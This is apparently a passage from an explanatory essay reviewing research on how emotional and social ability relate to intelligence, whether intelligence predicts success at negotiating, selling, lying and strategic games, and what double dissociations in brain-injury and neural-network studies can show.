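Other researchers have found a much closer relationship with g. In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave people a large battery of emotional and conventional tests and concluded that emotional intelligence belongs in the second layer of the hierarchy, alongside spatial and verbal ability. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) reports that the emotional tests loaded on the general factor almost as strongly as fluid intelligence and quantitative reasoning. Mayer has elsewhere put the correlation between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities at about 0.6.

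These figures and the average of 0.29 partly measure different things, which helps explain the apparent conflict. Bryan and Mayer averaged correlations that mostly came from individual tests. MacCann's team estimated what several emotional tests had in common, which removes anything specific to one test, such as skill at reading eyes in photographs.

We can apply the same idea to the averages in the table. If the people-centred tests all share one underlying ability, and the thing-centred tests share another, the correlation between the two abilities is the between-group average divided by the square root of the product of the two within-group averages. That is 0.29 / √(0.43 × 0.74), or about 0.51. This estimate is rough because it assumes the tests in each group have only one ability in common, which is doubtful for the social tests. But it shows how the same data can support both a weak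 correlation between particular skills and a moderate one between general social ability and general technical ability.

In *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*, Connolly, Lefevre and colleagues also found a link when they measured emotion recognition across several channels instead of with one kind of picture. Emotion recognition correlated with general intelligence at 0.55. The ability to recognise whose face it was had no relationship with intelligence, so the link does not extend to every skill that involves faces.

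### Emotion recognition

When researchers use a single test of emotion recognition, the correlations are lower. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) combined 77 correlations between the Eyes Test and intelligence, with 3,583 participants, and found an average of 0.24, without correcting for unreliability. Many of the original researchers had measured intelligence for other reasons and never published the correlation. Baker's team wrote to them and obtained data from 29 studies, which makes it less likely that the average contains only the more striking results.

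Baker and colleagues found that scores on the Eyes Test correlated about equally with verbal and nonverbal ability, at 0.24 and 0.25 on average. They had expected a stronger correlation with verbal ability, because earlier research had linked language to the perception of emotion and the students Peterson and Miller tested had shown that pattern. The average correlation was lower in studies that used the Wechsler scales, the best-known family of IQ tests, than in studies that used other tests (0.15 compared with 0.32). Baker and colleagues could not explain this difference, though the Wechsler studies more often involved people with conditions such as schizophrenia or brain injury.

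Individual results ranged from −0.34, in a group of six men, to 0.80, in a group of twenty people. In a group of twenty, a true correlation of 0.3 can easily be measured as anything from about −0.16 to 0.66, so a single small study can seem to support almost any view of how social ability relates to intelligence.

Tests that use other material give similar averages. Baker and colleagues cite Nora Murphy and Judith Hall's 2011 analysis of 36 studies in which people judged what actors were feeling, thinking or intending. The average correlation with intelligence was 0.19. In a more recent set of 133 samples, the correlation between emotion recognition and intelligence was also 0.19, and it was similar for learned knowledge, fluid intelligence, spatial ability, memory and speed. The correlation was higher for more reliable tests, and for tests that presented faces, voices and bodies together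 instead of still pictures.

Recognizing emotions seems to depend partly on how sensitive a person's senses are. In *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer (2017) tested 214 people and found that fluid intelligence and sensory sensitivity each explained some of the differences in emotion recognition that the other did not. Two equally intelligent people may therefore differ in this ability because one notices smaller changes in a face or voice.

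### Theory of mind and language

Tests of theory of mind often use stories, which seem to call for more explicit reasoning than photographs do. Di Tella, Ardito and colleagues (2020), in *On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions*, compared the two kinds of test in 81 adults, nearly all of them students. The participants took the Eyes Test and read two sets of short stories. To explain the events in one set, they had to work out what a character was thinking. The other set involved physical events and served as a check on whether they could follow a story. They also took a matrices test and a test of verbal reasoning, which correlated with the rest as follows:

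| | Mental-state stories | Physical stories | Eyes Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People who scored higher on matrix puzzles were better at explaining what characters in stories were thinking, but no better at judging mental states from people's eyes. Reading comprehension alone probably does not explain the link with the stories, since matrix scores correlated only weakly with performance on stories about physical events. But Di Tella and colleagues warn that the two sets of stories may not be equally difficult.

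With 81 people, the correlation between matrices and the Eyes Test could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.22. Baker's average of 0.25 for nonverbal tests is just above this range, so the true correlation is probably higher than zero. The correlation between matrices and the mental-state stories could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.56. Abstract reasoning therefore probably helps more with the stories than with the photographs, but how much more is very uncertain. Even for the stories, matrices and verbal reasoning together explained only 17 percent of the variation in scores.

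Di Tella's team mainly wanted to know whether theory of mind depends on executive functions, the processes people use to control their attention and behaviour. They tested four of these and found no significant correlation with either the Eyes Test or the mental-state stories. This fits poorly with process overlap theory, which attributes correlations between different abilities largely to such processes. However, people who were slower at switching between two sequences did somewhat worse on the stories (r = −0.26), a correlation that narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

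The strongest claim for a single ability comes from Thomas Coyle and colleagues (2018), who concluded that differences in theory of mind are due to "not much more than *g*". According to Navarro and colleagues, Coyle's team measured *g* by what students' scores had in common across the English, reading and mathematics sections of the ACT, another American admissions exam. They then calculated how much better or worse each student did on each section than *g* predicted. The students had also taken the Eyes Test and a test about social blunders in short stories. *g* strongly predicted what these two tests had in common, but the leftover differences in English, reading and mathematics did not.

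This does not show that theory of mind is little more than g. A special talent for understanding people would appear in the differences in theory of mind that g does not predict, rather than in the leftover differences in exam scores, which reflect skills specific to English, reading or mathematics exams.

Navarro and colleagues reanalysed an expanded version of the same dataset, from a study of intelligence and cooperation, with complete results for 278 students. They treated g as a total to which each exam contributes, rather than as a cause of the exam scores, and removed each exam's contribution in turn. They concluded that the relationship with theory of mind depended on the language exams and was not solely the effect of a general ability.

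The two conclusions are closer than they seem. Two of the three exam sections tested English, so Coyle's measure of g was largely verbal. Both theory of mind tests also involved words, and one required students to read stories. The results could mean that students who are good with language do well on tests that require it. Neither team's model included a matrices or spatial test, so their findings are weaker evidence about technical ability than the word "intelligence" suggests.

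Völker (2020) also found that, among 188 students, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions was related mainly to general knowledge, verbal fluency and vocabulary. In Bryan and Mayer's averages, vocabulary and comprehension correlated with the three people-centred intelligences at 0.35 to 0.41, slightly more than fluid intelligence did. Language probably explains part of the connection between social and technical scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since nonverbal tests correlate with the Eyes Test about as strongly as verbal ones do.

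### Whether the tests measure social ability

All these correlations are evidence about social ability only if people who score well on social tests are good with others in real life. Hendel and Brysbaert tested this assumption in 227 adults aged 30 to 60. The participants took four emotion tests. Two showed only people's eyes, one used short video clips of actors, and one described situations in writing. In one written item, they had to say how Eve was likely to feel when an irritating neighbour moved to another state, and the answer was relief. The participants also took tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and answered questionnaires about their friendships, loneliness, social confidence and interest in working with people.

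The four emotion tests correlated with one another and with vocabulary and general knowledge. When Hendel and Brysbaert generated 500 new datasets based on their results, the emotion tests and vocabulary fell into the same group at least 99 percent of the time. The emotion tests barely correlated with how participants described their social lives, though people who did well on the video test were somewhat less confident in social situations (r = −0.30).

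One explanation is that the tests mostly measure the same skills as ordinary intelligence tests. Another is that people are poor judges of their own social ability. Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld pooled 85 studies and found that people's ratings of their own ability to understand emotions correlated with their test scores at only 0.10. But Hendel and Brysbaert point out that the second explanation implies that people who say they are lonely may not really be lonely. Loneliness is a weak test of either explanation, because people can also be lonely for reasons unrelated to social skill, such as moving to a new city.

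People's behavior would be better evidence than their self-reports. Hendel and Brysbaert describe a study in which police officers judged emotions in body-camera footage. Officers with higher scores had used force less often over 18 months, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for shift and precinct. The high scorers may simply have had easier assignments.

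A further problem is that some tests score answers by agreement with other people. The most common test in Bryan and Mayer's collection, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, gives credit for answers that match those of a large sample or a panel of experts, much as the Eyes Test relies on its judges. This scoring can identify people who miss what most others notice, but not someone who sees more than the others do, because the test marks that person's answer wrong. A high score may also partly reflect knowledge of how people conventionally describe feelings.

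Unreliable tests, narrow samples and poor measurement of exceptional social skill tend to make the correlation look too low, while vocabulary and familiarity with multiple-choice tests tend to make it look too high. For comparing technical ability with social ability as a whole, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 seems most plausible, but this range applies only to understanding people and recognising their emotions, not to influencing them.

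### How common uneven profiles are

With a correlation of 0.3, many people can be excellent with machines and poor with people. To estimate how many, suppose that both abilities follow bell curves and that the relationship between them is equally strong at every level. If the correlation is r, people whose technical ability is x standard deviations above average will have social ability that averages r × x standard deviations above the population average and varies with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

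The most technically able 1 percent are all at least 2.33 standard deviations above average, and their average is 2.67. If r is 0.3, their average social ability is 0.3 × 2.67, or 0.8 standard deviations above the population average. The spread around each person's expected level is 0.95, so someone in the middle of the group falls below the population average if they are more than 0.84 of these units below expectation. About 20 percent of people are. Repeating the calculation for everyone in the top 1 percent and averaging the results gives the figures in this table, with social ability on an IQ-style scale:

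| Among the technical top 1 percent | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average social ability | 100 | 112 | 120 | 128 |
| Below average socially | 50% | 20% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| More than one standard deviation below average socially | 16% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.005% |
| Also in the social top 1 percent | 1% | 6% | 13% | 27% |

In a country with 50 million adults, 500,000 people would be in the technical top 1 percent. At a correlation of 0.3, about 100,000 of them would be below average socially, and about 15,000 would be more than a standard deviation below. At 0.7, the numbers would be about 3,000 and 25. These numbers depend heavily on the correlation, which researchers know only roughly.

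The table assumes that the correlation is equally strong at every level of ability, which is probably wrong. If abilities are less closely related among very able people, as Spearman thought, there will be more exceptions than the table suggests. Unreliable tests make uneven profiles look more common than they are. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the technical test and 0.6 for the social test, about 27 percent of the top technical scorers will score below average on the social test.

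*Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa* (Egeland, 2019) supports the general pattern. It compared 63 members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, with 101 people from the community. The Mensa members were better at recognising emotions on average. The two groups' scores were equally spread out, although some researchers had expected a socially weak minority to make the Mensa scores more varied. These results are close to what a modest correlation of 0.3 predicts, which is that a group with very high technical ability will have a higher average social ability than the population but almost the same spread. However, people who join Mensa may not be typical of everyone with a high IQ, and a group of 63 could easily miss a small minority.

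Someone with below-average social ability can still hold a conversation, tell a convincing lie and guess what a colleague wants. Nearly everyone below average in the table would pass the false-belief task, so these figures cannot show how often people with high technical ability lack a basic understanding of others.

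## Whether intelligence predicts success at persuading, bargaining and deceiving

To test whether intelligence helps people influence others, researchers have compared intelligence scores with outcomes such as the price a seller gets or the number of lies listeners believe. The results differ widely between kinds of influence.

### Negotiation

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) pooled the available studies in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits all helped predict how negotiations turned out. They looked at the money each negotiator obtained, the total value both sides obtained and how the negotiators felt about the deal. The relationships were stronger in the field than in the laboratory. For decades, most researchers had thought personal characteristics made little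 difference to negotiations, a belief the paper traced to an early review based on limited data.

Intelligence seems to help with some parts of negotiation more than others. Suppose a seller will accept no less than £4,000 for a used car and a buyer will pay no more than £5,000. One side gains every pound the other loses, so the result depends on who holds out longer. Researchers call this distributive bargaining.

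In integrative bargaining, both sides can gain. Suppose a job candidate and an employer disagree about salary and starting date. Getting their way on salary is worth 60 points to the candidate and 40 to the employer, and for the date these values are reversed. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 50 points. If the candidate gets the salary and the employer gets the date, each gets 60. To find this trade, they have to work out that each cares more about a different issue.

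Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, ran two negotiation simulations with management students who had three to four years of work experience on average. Cognitive ability made no difference when the students haggled over a fixed sum, but it was markedly related to the two sides' combined gain when they could trade concessions.

Personality mattered more in haggling, where extraverted and agreeable students got worse deals. Barry and Friedman had predicted this because sociable people tend to reveal more about what they want and pay more attention to the other side's opening offer, which can distort their idea of a reasonable price. The disadvantage was smaller among students who had set themselves ambitious targets.

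*Sense and sensibility*, a later experiment, did not find the same benefit of intelligence. Participants played an employee and a recruiter, and their general mental ability was unrelated to the outcome. People who were better at recognising emotions reached deals worth more in total, and their counterparts gained more. Understanding the other person seems to have made them better partners, which is different from being better at exploiting people.

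Even where intelligence helps, it only weakly predicts who will do well. In *Individual differences in negotiation*, Elfenbein (2021) describes the results for personal characteristics in general as relatively weak, and thinks researchers have paid too little attention to the fact that every negotiation involves two people. A stubborn negotiator may do well against someone who gives way easily but reach no deal with someone equally stubborn. Still, some people seem consistently better than others. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, Elfenbein and colleagues found that people perform at a similar level from one negotiation to the next, and that those with a positive attitude and high expectations tend to do well.

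Some effective tactics, such as showing anger, take little insight into the other side. Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues pooled 64 studies in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation* and found that negotiators who express negative emotions generally win larger concessions but lose the other side's trust.

### Selling

Salespeople persuade for a living, and employers record how much they sell. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (1998), Andrew Vinchur and colleagues pooled studies of what predicts success in sales jobs. General cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with actual sales. Supervisors may value things that intelligence helps with, such as knowing the products, or they may be impressed by clever people.

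Sales figures also depend on luck and on which customers a salesperson is given, which weakens any correlation with them. But this cannot fully explain the weak correlation with intelligence, because the drive to achieve correlated with sales at 0.41 and a forceful, energetic manner at 0.26. A more serious problem is that companies may hire only applicants intelligent enough for the job, and this narrower range of intelligence scores would lower the correlation. The result therefore suggests that motivation separates good salespeople from mediocre ones better than intelligence does, but someone of very low intelligence might still struggle.

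### Lying

Most research on deception tests how well people detect lies, usually from recordings. In 2012, Gordon Wright and colleagues designed a game that also measured how well people lie to someone in the same room (described in Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013, *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability*). Fifty-one adults first filled in a survey of their opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in public places. They then sat in circles of five or six strangers. On each turn, one player picked up a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth. The player spoke for about 20 seconds, and everyone else wrote down "truth" or "lie". The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

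The researchers could not simply count correct answers, because a judge who calls everything a lie will catch every lie. They used a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge who answers "lie" to 60 percent of the lies and 50 percent of the truths has a d′ of about 0.25, and one who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0. Each speaker also has a d′, based on how well the others could tell that speaker's lies from their truths, so good liars have a low d′.

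Players who were good at spotting lies were also harder to catch (r = −0.35). Neither skill was related to IQ, with no correlation as high as 0.19, but only 31 of the players took the IQ test. In a group that small, a true correlation of 0.3, about the same as between social and technical tests, would probably not reach statistical significance. Each player also spoke only 10 or 20 times, so luck must have affected the scores. The experiment makes a strong relationship between intelligence and lying unlikely, but it cannot rule out a modest one.

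Someone with only average social ability can expect to get away with many short lies, because people are poor at detecting them. The judges in the first experiment were right 54 percent of the time, which is also the average across earlier studies, and guessing would give 50 percent. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) describes a second experiment with 75 players, in which the judges did no better than chance.

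Whether people believe a speaker also depends on how honest the speaker seems. Wright and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found people differ a little in how well they detect lies, more in how easy their own lies are to detect, and most in how believable they are, whether or not they are lying. Someone with an honest face or a calm voice therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on reasoning.

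Composure may also help people deceive. In the first experiment, players took 6.5 seconds to start speaking when they were about to lie and 4.6 seconds when they were about to tell the truth. In both experiments, players with a smaller difference between these times tended to be harder to catch, although the correlations were only about 0.25.

### Predicting what other people will do

Persuasion and lying usually depend partly on how a person comes across. Economists have also studied strategic games in which appearance and manner play no part. In one, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

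A player who assumes that the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way picks two thirds of 33, which is 22. One more step gives 15. Economists call the number of steps a player's level, so that someone who chooses at random is at level 0 and someone who picks 33 is at level 1. In general, a player at level k picks

50 × (2/3)ᵏ

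This number gets closer and closer to 0. Everybody picking 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, because nobody can then do better by changing their own choice.

However, the player who reasons furthest does not always win. Suppose nine people pick 33 and a tenth, who has worked out the equilibrium, picks 0. The average is 29.7, and two thirds of that is 19.8. The nine are about 13 away from the target and the tenth is almost 20 away. The tenth player would have won by picking 22. To win, players need to reason one step further than the others, so they have to judge how far the others will reason.

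Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, had people play a game of this kind repeatedly. Those with higher cognitive ability chose numbers closer to the equilibrium, reasoned at higher levels and earned more money. They also reasoned at higher levels when their opponents were more able. The 2014 working paper also reports that less able players did not adjust to their opponents' ability. Agreeable and emotionally stable players learned faster too, but cognitive ability had a stronger effect.

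The more able players were therefore doing more than arithmetic. They also considered what their opponents were likely to think, which is a narrow form of theory of mind. Every player knows from the rules what the others want, and nobody has to interpret a facial expression or find the right words, so a person could be very good at this game and still not understand why a friend was upset.

### Cooperating over time

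In other games, players must decide whether a quick gain is worth losing someone's cooperation. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by cheating, whatever the other player does.

When the game is repeated, cheating can earn a player less than cooperating. Suppose there is always a 75 percent chance of another round, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 12 points each. A player who cheats at the start gets 5 points, but if the other player responds by cheating from then on, the remaining three rounds add only 3 more, for a total of 8. A player has to think beyond the current round to see that cheating is the worse choice.

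In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) created groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. Over time, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. The effect was strong in games where players had to weigh a short-term gain against a long-term loss. Groups that differed in conscientiousness or agreeableness also cooperated at different rates, but only temporarily.

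The intelligent players were playing with one another, so this is not evidence that they could get less able people to cooperate. A follow-up experiment suggests they may be bad at it. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when the partners were less able. In another game, two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, and each preferred a different one. When the difference between the payoffs was small, knowing each other's intelligence made it harder to agree because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

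### The wish to manipulate and skill at it

Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for three personality traits that involve exploiting others. Machiavellianism is a cynical willingness to manipulate people, narcissism is a sense of superiority and a need for admiration, and psychopathy combines a lack of remorse with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Intelligent people might score higher on these traits, like the brilliant manipulators common in fiction, or lower, because people who cannot get what they want by ability may resort to manipulation.

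O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, called these the "evil genius" and "compensatory" hypotheses and found support for neither. Across 48 samples with 10,313 participants, the average correlations of intelligence with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, analysed 143 studies, most of them about psychopathy, and found similar correlations of 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism and −0.08 for psychopathy. The negative correlation for psychopathy came from its impulsive and criminal aspects. Superficial charm and the tendency to manipulate were unrelated to intelligence.

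An average near zero can hide differences between groups. O'Boyle and colleagues found that Machiavellianism's correlation with intelligence was 0.08 among students and −0.04 among other adults. When Michels combined the original data from seven studies of psychopathy, with 966 participants, its correlation with intelligence was −0.32, much stronger than in most of the individual studies. He could not tell whether this was a coincidence or whether the participants within each study had been too similar. Neither result supports the idea that people with these traits tend to be highly intelligent.

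These studies measure whether people want to manipulate others, not whether they are good at it. Michels criticises researchers for assuming that the two go together, and points out that there is no convincing evidence that people with high Machiavellianism scores plan their behaviour carefully. In the second lying experiment, Wright and colleagues tested the assumption directly by giving their 75 players questionnaires on all three traits. None of the traits was related to how well people lied or detected lies. In other research, Machiavellian people reported telling more lies than others, but a meta-analysis found no sign that they were better at lying.

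Machiavellian people do not reliably do better in negotiations or at work. Barry and Friedman mention one study in which Machiavellian negotiators outperformed others and another in which they did worse. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (2012), which covered 245 samples and 43,907 people, O'Boyle's group found that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to perform slightly worse in their jobs.

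Practice may matter more than having a manipulative personality. In the second lying experiment, people who considered lying more acceptable were harder to catch (r = −0.25). Wright and colleagues suggest that such people lie more often and so get better at it. They found little support for the alternative explanation that these people feel less guilty or anxious when they lie. But the evidence for practice is thin. The researchers compared five traits with four measures of performance, and two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance.

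### Which kinds of influence draw on reasoning

Intelligence helps most when someone can work out what to do from each side's goals and the results of each choice. This is true of the guessing game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and probably of finding a trade that benefits both sides, although negotiation experiments have produced conflicting results. A person with high technical ability is therefore likely to be good at this kind of strategy, even if they are awkward in conversation.

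Intelligence seems to matter much less when success depends on how another person reacts in the moment. People who are willing to hold out and who aim high do better at haggling. Sales depend more on drive and an energetic manner than on intelligence, and short lies succeed mostly because listeners are bad at spotting them and some people look honest. Practice could improve all of these skills, but the studies measured practice only indirectly, if at all.

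The lying experiments tested only short statements of opinion, and a long deception might depend much more on intelligence. Someone who runs a fraud for years has to remember what each victim believes, keep the story consistent and anticipate who will check it. Those tasks are closer to the strategic games than to telling a stranger a 20-second lie about smoking.

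## What a dissociation proves and what it does not

To find out whether one person could lose social ability and keep technical ability, neuropsychologists look for dissociations, usually in people with brain injuries. Correlations across a population cannot answer this question. The French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud stated the principle in 1825 that two activities are separate if damage can disrupt each one without the other. Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the first clear working definition for research in 1955, and in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Tim Shallice examined when the inference holds.

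### From one patient to two

Suppose that after an injury, a woman solves matrix puzzles normally but can no longer spot the blunders in faux pas stories. This is a single dissociation. The injury may have damaged something that social understanding needs and abstract reasoning does not. But one task may be harder than the other, as with the two ways of judging photographs in the Eyes Test study. An injury that reduced her attention in general might leave her enough for the puzzles but too little for the stories.

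Now suppose a second patient follows the stories well but fails the puzzles. If the stories were simply harder, he should have failed those first. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a well-known example from reading. One patient, KT, could read all the regular words and made-up words he was given but only 47 percent of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "mint". Another, WB, could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have one system for recognising whole words and another for turning letters into sounds by rule.

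To rule out the possibility that two patients differ only in how much attention they have left, each patient has to outscore the other on one task. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 90 percent on the puzzles and 70 percent on the stories, while a severely injured patient scores 20 and 40. Each is better at a different task, but the mildly injured patient did better on both, so attention may still be the only difference. Puzzle scores might hold up at first and then collapse once attention falls below a certain level.

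### Other ways to separate two tasks

Even a proper double dissociation can mislead. A blister on the palm might stop someone rowing but not typing, and a cut fingertip might do the reverse, but this would not show that the body has separate systems for rowing and typing. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that, as a general principle, double dissociations cannot reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

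Mental tests also differ in several ways at once. Raven's matrices are visual and need almost no language, while the faux pas test requires people to listen, remember and explain. A patient with a language impairment could fail the stories, and one with impaired vision could fail the puzzles, even if both understood people and reasoned normally. This is why the control questions about the plot matter so much. The most informative comparisons use two tasks that differ only in whether they concern people.

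John Dunn and Kim Kirsner raised a more general objection in 1988 and returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). They showed that a double dissociation does not, in general, prove that two processes are at work. For example, a single trait may help with one task and hurt another. A cautious person might score 90 on a test that penalises wrong answers and 40 on a timed test, while a hasty person might score 40 and 90. These scores form a double dissociation, although the two people differ only in how cautious they are.

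Dunn and Kirsner identified a stronger pattern, called a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. Suppose a third person scores 30 on both tests. Caution alone cannot explain this, because anyone hasty enough to score 30 on the first test should do very well on the second. A reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes, as Kadlec and van Rooij explain, but it does not identify them. Brain injuries often impair several abilities at once, so researchers who include patients poor at both tasks may well find this pattern.

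Some systems produce double dissociations without separate parts. One of Shallice's examples is the visual cortex, which contains a map of what a person sees. Damage at one end of the map can blind someone in one part of their field of view, and damage at the other end can blind someone else in a different part, but no natural boundary divides the map between them. Even when a system has separate parts, double dissociations may not identify them. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that the resulting dissociations would typically not correspond to its real components.

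### How unusual one patient's scores are

Healthy people's abilities are uneven too, so researchers need to know how often a gap as large as the patient's occurs without an injury. Take a patient whose reasoning is 0.5 standard deviations above average and whose social understanding is 2.5 below. On an IQ-style scale, these scores would be about 108 and 63. The gap is 3.0 standard deviations. If the two tests correlate at r, the gaps between healthy people's scores have a standard deviation of

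√(2 − 2r)

If the two tests correlate at 0.3, the difference between people's standardized scores has a standard deviation of 1.18, so the patient's gap is about 2.5 times as large as a typical one. If the gaps follow a bell curve, roughly one person in ninety has a gap at least this large in either direction. In a country with 50 million adults, about 280,000 people would have a gap this large in favor of reasoning. If the tests correlated at 0.5, only about one person in 370 would have such a gap in either direction, and at 0.7, about one in 9,000. The same scores are therefore stronger evidence of an unusual separation when the two abilities are more strongly correlated.

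Researchers have often used a looser rule, which counts anyone who is impaired on one test and within normal limits on another. If "impaired" means scoring in the bottom 5 percent, and the tests correlate at 0.3, about one healthy person in twelve meets this rule. Someone can meet it by scoring just below the cut-off on one test and just above it on the other. In 2005, John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite proposed that the gap between the two scores must also be unusual compared with the gaps in a control group. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies* tested both rules on simulated data. The looser rule often classified healthy people as having a dissociation, while the stricter one rarely did.

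A small control group weakens the conclusion further. The figure of one in ninety assumes that researchers know the exact average, spread and correlation in the healthy population, but they may have estimated all three from ten people. If those ten happen to be unusually alike, an ordinary patient will look extreme. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, therefore recommend tests based on the t-distribution, which allows for this uncertainty. For a single score and n controls, the calculation is

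t = (patient's score − controls' average) / (controls' standard deviation × √((n + 1)/n))

With ten controls, a score 2.5 standard deviations below their average gives a t of −2.38. About one healthy person in 50 would score that low, compared with one in 160 if the controls' mean and standard deviation exactly matched those of the healthy population. A similar correction to the gap between the two tests raises the estimated share of healthy people with a gap that large from one in 90 to roughly one in 25. The patient may still have a real dissociation, but a gap that common among healthy people is weak evidence of it.

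Selective publication can also make chance differences look like a double dissociation. If a hospital tested 1,000 patients whose injuries had no selective effect on either ability, about eleven should still have a gap of at least 3.0 standard deviations between the two abilities, five or six in each direction. A researcher who published one case from each direction would have a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) show that an artificial neural network with only one mechanism can produce apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the extreme ends of a bell curve. Patterson and Plaut recommend studying whole series of patients and giving as much attention to abilities that fail together as to those that separate.

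Retesting a patient with different tests helps rule out chance. It cannot show that the injury caused the gap, because some people were already good at reasoning and poor with others before their injury. To show that, researchers need evidence of what the patient was like before the injury, such as school records or descriptions from family and colleagues.

### A double dissociation without separate modules

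Even if an injury did cause the gap, the two abilities may not depend on separate parts of the brain. The best-known demonstration is Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). He analysed an artificial neural network that he and Shallice had built to imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. People with this disorder make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually find concrete words easier than abstract ones.

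The network in Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) learned to read 40 words, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact" that differ by one letter. It converted the letters of each word into a meaning, and the meaning into sounds. The meanings were combinations of 98 features, such as being made of metal or involving change. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words had 4.7. The direct route from letters to meaning ran through ten intermediate units and produced an approximate meaning, which another ten "clean-up" units corrected. Concrete and abstract words both used all of these units.

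After training, the network read every word correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed connections at random from one place at a time, and repeated this 50 times for each place and amount of damage. These are the average percentages of words the network still read correctly after two kinds of damage:

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of those from letters to intermediate units | 53 | 25 |
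| 70 percent of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28 | 43 |

Damage to the direct route mostly affected abstract words, while severe damage to the clean-up connections mostly affected concrete ones. A concrete word has enough features to activate the clean-up units strongly, so they can repair its meaning when the direct route is faulty. An abstract word activates them only weakly and depends more on the direct route, so it often survives when the clean-up units stop working.

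Human patients show both patterns. According to Bullinaria, a patient called PW read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract ones, while another, CAV, read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract ones. The traditional conclusion would be that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words, but the network had no such separate systems.

Plaut also found that lesions of the same size could have quite different effects. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, note that random damage to either pathway in his model could produce either deficit, so two patients with damage in the same place might form a double dissociation. They trained ten versions of a simpler network with only two sets of units, made ten copies of each and removed 10 to 80 percent of the connections. Damage to the connections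 from sounds to meanings produced double dissociations at every severity, but damage to those among the meaning units impaired only concrete words.

### How far the simulation reaches

Bullinaria thinks Plaut's result is correct but less radical than it sounds. The two damaged parts of the network had different functions, and concrete and abstract words relied on them to different degrees. On this view, the network had functional specialisation even though its parts did not correspond to categories such as "concrete" and "abstract", and the dispute over whether to call those parts modules is largely about terminology.

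He also warns that small networks can be misleading, because a single unit may matter so much that it acts like a module. In 1995, he and Chater found that apparent double dissociations disappeared when they made networks larger and spread the processing across more units. Only single dissociations remained, in which the items that were easiest to learn were also the hardest to lose. Plaut and Shallice's network had only ten units in each hidden layer, which may explain some of the variation between equivalent lesions but probably not the opposite averages in the table, each from 50 lesions.

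Bullinaria produced a double dissociation in a larger network with no specialised regions. He trained it on 200 items that followed a rule and 20 that did not, and showed it the exceptions about 30 times as often. Light damage mainly affected the regular items, and heavy damage mainly affected the exceptions. He could get opposite patterns by choosing the right amounts of two kinds of damage. This took careful balancing, so such cases may be rare. But he points out that real languages have a similar balance, because irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often.

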